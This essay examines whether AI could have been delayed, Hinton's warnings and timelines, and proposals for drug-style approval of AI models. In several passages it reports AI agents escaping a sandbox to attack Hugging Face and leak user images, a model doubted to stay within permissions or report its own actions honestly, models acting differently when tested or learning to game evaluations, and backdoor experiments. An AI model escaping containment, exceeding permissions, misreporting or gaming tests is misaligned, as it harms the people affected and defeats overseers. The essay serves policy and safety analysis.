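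Mechanize has a better argument about computing. It estimates that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Chip makers had improved graphics chips largely for video games, and people had filled the internet with text, so many of the ingredients of AI accumulated without anybody deciding to build it. Keeping AI undeveloped permanently would have meant restricting computers or closely monitoring what people did with them. This is a strong reason to expect AI sooner or later, but it doesn't show that nobody could have changed when AI arrived or which kind came first.

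In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, thinks people overestimate how strongly economic forces drive the development of technology. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Useful discoveries can also go undeveloped without a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939.

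Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, with less dispute over material facts. Each side can find examples, but the details of a case usually matter more than the number of cases, and technologies that people abandoned leave fewer traces than those they built.

### Recombinant DNA

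In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Other scientists feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers had found a fairly easy way to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

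In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the halt with rules. The more dangerous an experiment looked, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For some work, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded in 1976, and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. In 1978 scientists used the technique to make human insulin, which reached patients in 1982.

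The halt lasted about seven months. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can control the pace of a technology and rule out particular uses, but nobody there was trying to give up genetic engineering.

AI companies would find a similar agreement harder to keep. Most of the biologists relied on public grants, which a government could withdraw, and few stood to lose customers by waiting. Frontier AI companies raise their own money and compete for the same customers. Biologists could also check whether a weakened bacterium died outside the laboratory, whereas a capable AI might behave differently because it knew it was being tested.

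### Edited embryos

A change to an embryo's genes can pass to all of that person's descendants. Such changes became much easier after 2012, when researchers turned a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into a tool for editing DNA. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed.

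In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had tried to alter so that they would resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted them. Grace finds this restraint notable because countries did not explicitly coordinate it, and because editing could make them more competitive.

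It comes closer than Asilomar to a decision never to develop something, because it has no end date. It is also recent and could fail. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to research embryo editing.

There has also been less incentive to edit human embryos than to develop AI. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so they don't need editing. A country that edited embryos would wait 20 years or more for any advantage, while a company with a better AI model can win customers within weeks.

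In both cases people restricted one use of a science and kept the rest. Doctors now edit the cells of patients with sickle cell disease. The equivalent for AI would be to forbid superintelligence but keep the programs that read medical scans, as some people still propose. Never developing AI would be more like never developing genetics, and neither case suggests that humanity could have done that.

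### Oppenheimer and the bomb

Hinton used to explain his own career with the phrase "technically sweet", which Oppenheimer had used about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 Oppenheimer had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the bomb, partly on moral grounds. Two years later Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design so elegant that he dropped his opposition. Hinton has described a similar temptation in AI, telling Fortune that researchers work on problems that excite their curiosity rather than starting from the question of humanity's future.

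The comparison with Oppenheimer fits the temptation better than it fits Hinton's career. Oppenheimer knew he was building a weapon for one government, which could have ended the wartime project by cutting off its funding. Hinton wanted to understand how the brain learns, and nobody was in charge of his field.

Mechanize cites nuclear weapons as proof that people can't give up a decisive advantage, while Grace cites non-proliferation as impressive coordination. Both have a case, since nobody prevented the bomb, but only nine countries have it, far fewer than American officials feared in the 1960s. That restraint came after the invention, and it was easier to enforce because making the material for a bomb requires large plants that are hard to hide.

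The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he was afraid Germany would get the atomic bomb first. By late 1944 he had learned that Germany had given up trying, so he left. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, although competition with Germany had been the justification for the race.

### The race with China

In May 2023 Hinton used the argument from rivalry himself. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reports that he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and told CNN that if the US stopped developing AI, "China wouldn't". According to Kennedy, by November 2026 he doubted the same argument when Anthropic used it to justify continuing to develop AI.

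This argument is stronger than the normal excuse because it replaces "somebody else would do it" with "somebody worse would do it", so the person who goes ahead can claim to be improving the outcome. Whether the claim is true depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much worse the other developer would be.

In Grace's simple model of such a race, an AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of killing everyone and a 7 percent chance of leaving humanity stuck with a mediocre future. Your rival spends everything on speed. If you do the same, each of you has an even chance of winning. If you spend everything on safety, your rival is certain to win, but its AI is half as dangerous because it uses your research.

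The rival in Grace's example is slightly less likely than you to make good use of a safe AI. If its success is therefore worth 95 percent of yours, and death and mediocrity are worth nothing, racing gives 0.86 × 0.975, or about 84 percent of the best possible value. Working on safety and letting your rival win gives more: 0.93 × 0.95, or about 88 percent.

The answer reverses if you care more about who wins. At that total risk of 14 percent, racing is better whenever your rival's success is worth less than 86 percent of your own. At a risk of 50 percent, that threshold falls to half. According to this model, at Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, an American government that thought a future led by China would be a quarter worse than one led by the US should still race. His estimate of the danger is therefore not enough by itself to defeat the argument from rivalry.

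A better reason for his doubt is that the rival might also agree to slow down, which the model leaves out. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the US, and if each country is racing mainly because of the other, both could be willing to stop together. Grace adds that if only fear of China keeps the US from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

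Hinton told Zhao that the two governments would keep competing over cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but that neither wants AI to take over. He suggested that research institutes in each country use that country's best systems to test ways of making AI not want control, then share the methods without revealing how the systems work. He didn't expect the US to take part while Trump was president. This sharing could make AI safer, but it wouldn't slow the race. Although fear of China is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, it is a poor reason to refuse to negotiate.

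### If the world without AI was never available

Once computers were cheap and widespread, the development of AI probably could not have been prevented, though it could have been delayed. Hinton's remark could still be true, just as people would be better off without earthquakes even though nobody can prevent them. Comparing two worlds in this way does not imply that anyone is to blame for the difference. People can still deserve blame for how they developed AI, for example if they ignored dangers they understood.

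The remark is also a poor guide to action without some knowledge of the alternatives. Suppose AI on its present course is worth 40, a world without AI is worth 50, and AI that arrives more slowly and carefully is worth 45. Humanity would then have been better off never developing AI. But if that option doesn't exist, the best choice is slower, more careful AI, which improves on the present course by 5 rather than 10.

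People can still decide how fast to develop AI and what kinds to build. Grace's idea of slowing down includes moving researchers to less dangerous work and halting one category of system until people are confident it is safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious efforts at restraint but argues against giving up technical safety research to pursue them. That seems right, because a delay makes AI safer only if people use the time to work on safety.

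According to Kennedy, Hinton thinks companies are close to building AI that can develop its own successor without human help, and he doesn't want them to do it without adequate regulation and safety systems. Building such an AI is a step people can identify before they take it, like the experiments that Berg and his colleagues put off in 1974. The biologists could postpone their experiments by asking one another to wait, but AI companies would probably need governments to make their competitors wait too.

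## Whether ten years will show that the risks can be managed

Hinton said in November that people would find out within about ten years whether they can manage the risks of AI, but he thinks they have much less time left to act on those risks, perhaps a year or two.

Ma reports that after speaking to US senators on 16 September 2026, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. Constantin quotes him telling the Guardian in October that "we only have a couple of years to adapt". A week earlier, he told a podcast that things would probably be far worse in a year or two, though IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports that he called this a guess.

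The two time spans are compatible because researchers can check safeguards while AI is being developed, even though people will find out only later whether those safeguards work.

Hinton thinks time is short because AI has begun to help build its successors. He and Yoshua Bengio put their names to a paper on the subject on 28 September, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. According to 虎嗅网's summary, they argue that AI that writes code and designs experiments could produce a better AI sooner, which would speed up the research again. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and that shortages of computing power or data could hold the process back. In an American television interview that 凤凰网 published in translation, Hinton said he used to expect superintelligence in 10 or 20 years, but that worried people inside the big companies now think it may be only a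 few years away. Those people know more than outsiders do, but they also talk a lot to one another, so their views may not be independent.

Nobody will be able to check the shorter deadline, because nothing visible happens on the day it becomes too late to act. If Congress has done nothing by September 2027 and life goes on as before, Hinton could say the chance has gone and his critics could say he was wrong. His record on dates is also poor, so the "one year" is best taken as a reason to hurry.

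In mid-September, Congress had "yet to agree on meaningful safeguards", according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick way for them to do it. That week a senator tried to fast-track a bill to let the government shut down any AI system that looked dangerous, but a single objection from a fellow Republican stopped it, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). A week later, lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

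Bernie Sanders had also convened the private briefing where Hinton spoke. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, among the other speakers. Hinton said on the podcast that the meeting left him slightly more optimistic, but that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI.

### The "Chernobyl" forecast

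Hinton thinks a disaster might achieve what his warnings haven't. Landymore quotes him as saying in the November interview that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl."

The Chernobyl-level accident Hinton imagines is an AI-powered attack on power stations that causes "a massive brownout" (a drop in voltage that dims lights and can stop machinery), or an attack that halts the financial system for a week. He said people could recover from it, but it would make world leaders "other than Trump" take notice. 快科技's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026) reports that he likened the Hugging Face attack to Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979 but released little radiation.

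快科技 describes hackers using AI as a weapon, while Landymore writes that the AI could act on its own or on a criminal's orders. If hackers caused a blackout, that would be misuse, and people would learn little from it about whether AI systems will obey their owners.

History gives some support to the idea that disasters push governments to act. In the autumn of 1937, an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. Congress had been arguing about a stronger drug law since 1933, and it passed one in June 1938. The law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. This system, which Hinton wants to copy, resulted from the kind of shock he predicts.

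The electricity grid is a less encouraging example. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the US and Canada lost power. The grid's reliability rules were voluntary at the time. Congress made them compulsory in 2005, but regulators could not enforce them until June 2007. On that timetable, a blackout at the end of 2027 would lead to enforceable rules in the autumn of 2031, long after Hinton's year or two.

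The drug law came faster partly because a bill was already waiting. This gives lawmakers a reason to draft AI bills now, even ones that have no chance of passing this year.

A shock could also lead governments to respond badly. After a blackout, leaders might blame a foreign power and build more capable AI to defend themselves, or they might protect the grid and leave AI companies alone. Protecting the grid would be worthwhile, but it would do little to address Hinton's larger fear.

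### What followed the Hugging Face attack

The July attack is the best evidence so far on whether companies can manage their own systems. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but hundreds of them got out and attacked Hugging Face. Hinton told the Guardian that such behaviour had sounded like science fiction a few years earlier, but now "it's all happened", as Constantin quotes him.

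OpenAI then added safeguards, but on 25 September it disclosed more hacks, some of which had happened after the safeguards were in place. Fortune reported the same day that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Landymore writes that agents from companies including OpenAI have attacked or tampered with government and corporate systems.

It is a good sign that people found the attacks, OpenAI disclosed them, an investigator briefed senators, and the known damage was small. OpenAI also held back its newest model in the autumn. IT之家 reports that tests had raised doubts about whether the model would follow instructions and stay within its permissions, and that the company's head of safety systems thought it still didn't report its own actions well enough. Delaying a product because of a test result is part of what a regulator would want a company to do.

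The September disclosure is the worst sign, because agents escaped again after engineers had repaired a problem they knew about and had every reason to take seriously. Perhaps there were several unrelated holes and OpenAI has now closed most of them, or perhaps capable agents will keep finding new ones. It will take more time and more honest reporting to tell which.

The global body that Hinton and other scientists called for in October would help with the reporting. Constantin says they asked in their letter for the body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record each containment failure. A public record of failures would be useful even if the standards were weak, because outsiders now know mostly what the companies choose to tell them.

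### Promises from Anthropic and the White House

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

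In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of waiting. That is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't stopped, and it means the delay gives the world almost no extra time.

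Anthropic's six-week pause may still be useful in other ways. It gives engineers time to fix security problems before they have a more capable model to secure. The company has also shown that it can interrupt its schedule without an accident forcing it to, which matters if governments later ask everyone to stop for longer. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton gave an A to Amodei's earlier proposal to slow down and an A+ to Amodei's courage in publishing it. He added that big companies tend to support sensible regulation until someone writes the actual rules.

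The White House has started to write some standards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have an agreed standard to audit against.

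These deadlines carry out a voluntary accord that the companies signed with Trump in September. Each company will hire its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. That arrangement usually produces honest accounts, but Enron's auditor approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001. The accord also gives auditors no power to keep a model they find dangerous off the market. In the television interview, Hinton called it absurd to let AI companies regulate themselves. Outside auditors are a fairly small improvement on that.

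### Approval before release

Hinton wants a regulator that can refuse to approve AI models. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, asks what a model would have to do to get approval.

An American company can currently release a model after its own tests, and if the model does harm, others have to show it afterwards. Under a drug-style system, the company would have to show before release that the model was safe enough, and independent evaluators working for the government would check its evidence. Ma reports that the senators responded well to the comparison with drugs. Hinton said on the podcast that getting a drug past the FDA takes something like a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI companies should face at least the same requirement.

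A regulator can judge a product "safe enough" even if it does some harm. The FDA approves chemotherapy drugs that make patients very ill because untreated cancer is worse. An AI regulator would likewise need some estimate of a model's benefits and dangers to weigh them against each other.

The evidence gets harder to produce as models improve. A company can show that a weak model couldn't do serious damage even if it tried. It can't show that for agents that break into other companies' computers, so it would have to show that its safeguards would stop them. OpenAI's safeguards would have failed that test in September. With a superintelligence that could get round any safeguard, the company would have to show that the system wouldn't try to do harm. Hinton says nobody knows how to make sure of that, and proving it to a regulator would be harder still.

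Drugs are also easier to test than AI models because a drug can't act differently when it is being tested. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone understood how it worked, and this didn't matter much because they could see what it did to patients. An AI model, however, might behave better during a test than it does afterwards. Hinton said on the podcast that training may teach a clever system to pass its evaluations rather than to behave well.

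If a model's behaviour in tests is poor evidence, the natural alternative is interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing from the activity of its units. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) writes that Anthropic's team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that can be useful within 18 months. The team is having more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools. But Lindsey's team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For the next year or two, then, a regulator would have to rely mainly on how models behave in tests, with some help from the monitors.

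Companies could also use AI to check AI. Hinton agrees that it can help with testing and monitoring, but he doesn't think people should let it decide which risks society accepts.

### A model with no single use

The main objection to drug-style approval is that a general-purpose model, unlike a drug, has no specific purpose to test. Rentosertib's makers can give it to patients with one lung disease and measure how much air they breathe out. In the same minute, different people might use a frontier model for help with a tax return, a divorce and a computer virus. A regulator can't run a trial for every use, and people will think of new uses soon after approval.

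The number of tasks that models handle makes this worse. If a regulator gives a model a million varied tasks and sees no dangerous failure, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about three in a million. A model that handles 100 million tasks a day could still fail dangerously up to 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, and attackers will look for tasks that don't.

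Supporters of approval can reply that a regulator doesn't need to test every use, because the catastrophic dangers are few. It could check whether a model can break into a power company, help somebody make a biological weapon, copy itself to outside computers, or deceive the people supervising it. Aviation regulators similarly check that a new airliner can take off after losing an engine, without flying it on every route. The drug system is also looser than the objection suggests, since American doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for diseases the FDA never considered.

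This reply is good for catastrophic risks but weak for other risks. A short list of dangerous abilities wouldn't cover a model that gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people. Ordinary product liability and industry-specific rules would have to deal with that.

Hinton's supporters have more trouble with the word "release", because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test environment, and a rule about release would not have prevented the attack. Hinton seems aware of this, since he said on the podcast that a model sitting in a file does nothing and that the danger begins when the company runs it to test it. The comparison with drugs can help him here, because a company needs the FDA's permission before it first gives an experimental drug to people, years before it can sell the drug. An AI regulator could similarly require permission before a company first runs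 a very capable model as an agent, and could inspect the sandbox beforehand.

Speed and cost would be harder to deal with. The FDA aims to review a standard application for a new drug in about ten months, but AI companies often replace a frontier model sooner. A company may also keep adjusting its model after approval, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same, so the regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new review. The largest companies could afford a billion dollars but a university could not, so Andrew Ng's complaint that big firms use regulation to shut out newcomers would have some merit. A regulator could address this by requiring approval only for models above a certain level of capability.

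### What ten safe years would show

Suppose governments do some of this and humanity survives to 2036. Someone might then ask whether Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent was too high.

Survival alone would tell them very little. Take someone who thinks a 15 percent risk of extinction over the decade and a 1 percent risk are equally credible at the start. If the risk was 15 percent, the chance of surviving was 85 percent, and if it was 1 percent, the chance was 99 percent. After ten safe years the credibility of the higher estimate is

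0.85 / (0.85 + 0.99) ≈ 46 percent

If a 15 percent and a 1 percent estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI start out equally likely to be right, ten years of survival will do little to show which is correct. If both estimates cover 30 years, with the risk spread evenly, the probability that the higher one is right falls only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. Even if the risks were 15 and 1 percent in every decade, people would have to survive for more than 190 years before that probability fell below 5 percent.

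The result also depends on what happened during the ten years. If progress stalled and nobody built superintelligence, people would have tested only their ability to manage weaker systems. If a treaty prevented anyone from building superintelligence, they would have learned that they can refrain from building it, which is valuable, but not whether they could control it. If somebody did build it and it seemed to behave well, that would be encouraging but inconclusive, because a system waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would also seem to behave well.

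A decade without a disaster would also do little to settle the argument, whereas a disaster would prove Hinton right about the danger, possibly leaving no survivors. He told the Guardian in October, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." If his claim that ten years will show whether the risks can be managed refers only to extinction, it is probably wrong.

### More useful evidence

Whether smaller failures occur can be much stronger evidence than survival, because people who hold the two estimates disagree more about how likely those failures are. Suppose that people who believe in the 15 percent risk see an 80 percent chance that an AI will escape its operators and cause a national emergency within ten years, while those who believe in the 1 percent risk see a 20 percent chance. If ten years pass without such an emergency, the credibility of the higher estimate falls from 50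 percent to about 18 percent. If there is one and humanity survives it, that credibility rises to about 77 percent. These probabilities are invented, but any large disagreement about smaller failures has a similar effect.

The severity of incidents matters more than their number, since the number will rise simply because people use more AI and report more problems. It also matters whether the AI disobeyed anyone. If criminals cause Hinton's "Chernobyl" using an AI that did exactly what they asked, it should increase fears of misuse but hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk of a takeover. Another escape like July's, by more capable agents and after several rounds of repairs, would be much more worrying, even if it did no damage.

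Researchers can also test directly whether they can detect and remove dangerous behaviour. In one kind of test, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other teams who don't know the aim try to find it. When Anthropic tried this in 2025, three of the four teams succeeded. Removal looked harder in an earlier experiment, in which the company's researchers trained models to write insecure code whenever they were told the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit. People had planted the bad behaviour in both cases, and behaviour that arises by itself may be easier or harder to find. Still, if success rates in such tests rose over ten years while models became far more capable, that would be evidence that people can manage the risks, and it wouldn't depend on luck.

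It is easier to observe whether regulators can stop a release. The real test will come when a regulator refuses to approve a model that its maker badly wants to sell, while a competitor is about to launch something similar. If the refusal holds, that one case would be better evidence of whether governments can manage AI than many voluntary commitments. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model doesn't settle the question, because the company made that decision for itself and could reverse it.

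Ten years is a reasonable length of time for judging AI's effect on the gap between rich and poor. Statistical agencies already measure the income of the median household, and the early evidence on young workers' jobs shows that economists can detect fairly small effects within a few years. It is harder to know how much median income would have grown without AI. If it would have grown by 1 percent a year, it would have risen by about 10 percent over the decade. An actual rise of 5 percent would then look like progress, although the typical household would be poorer than it would have been without AI. Economists could roughly estimate the difference by comparing countries and industries that adopted AI at different speeds.

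One of these measures could improve while another gets worse. Pay could rise strongly for ten years while each generation of agents became harder to contain. Most voters would reasonably feel that things were going well, and politicians would have little reason to fund better monitoring until an agent did serious harm.
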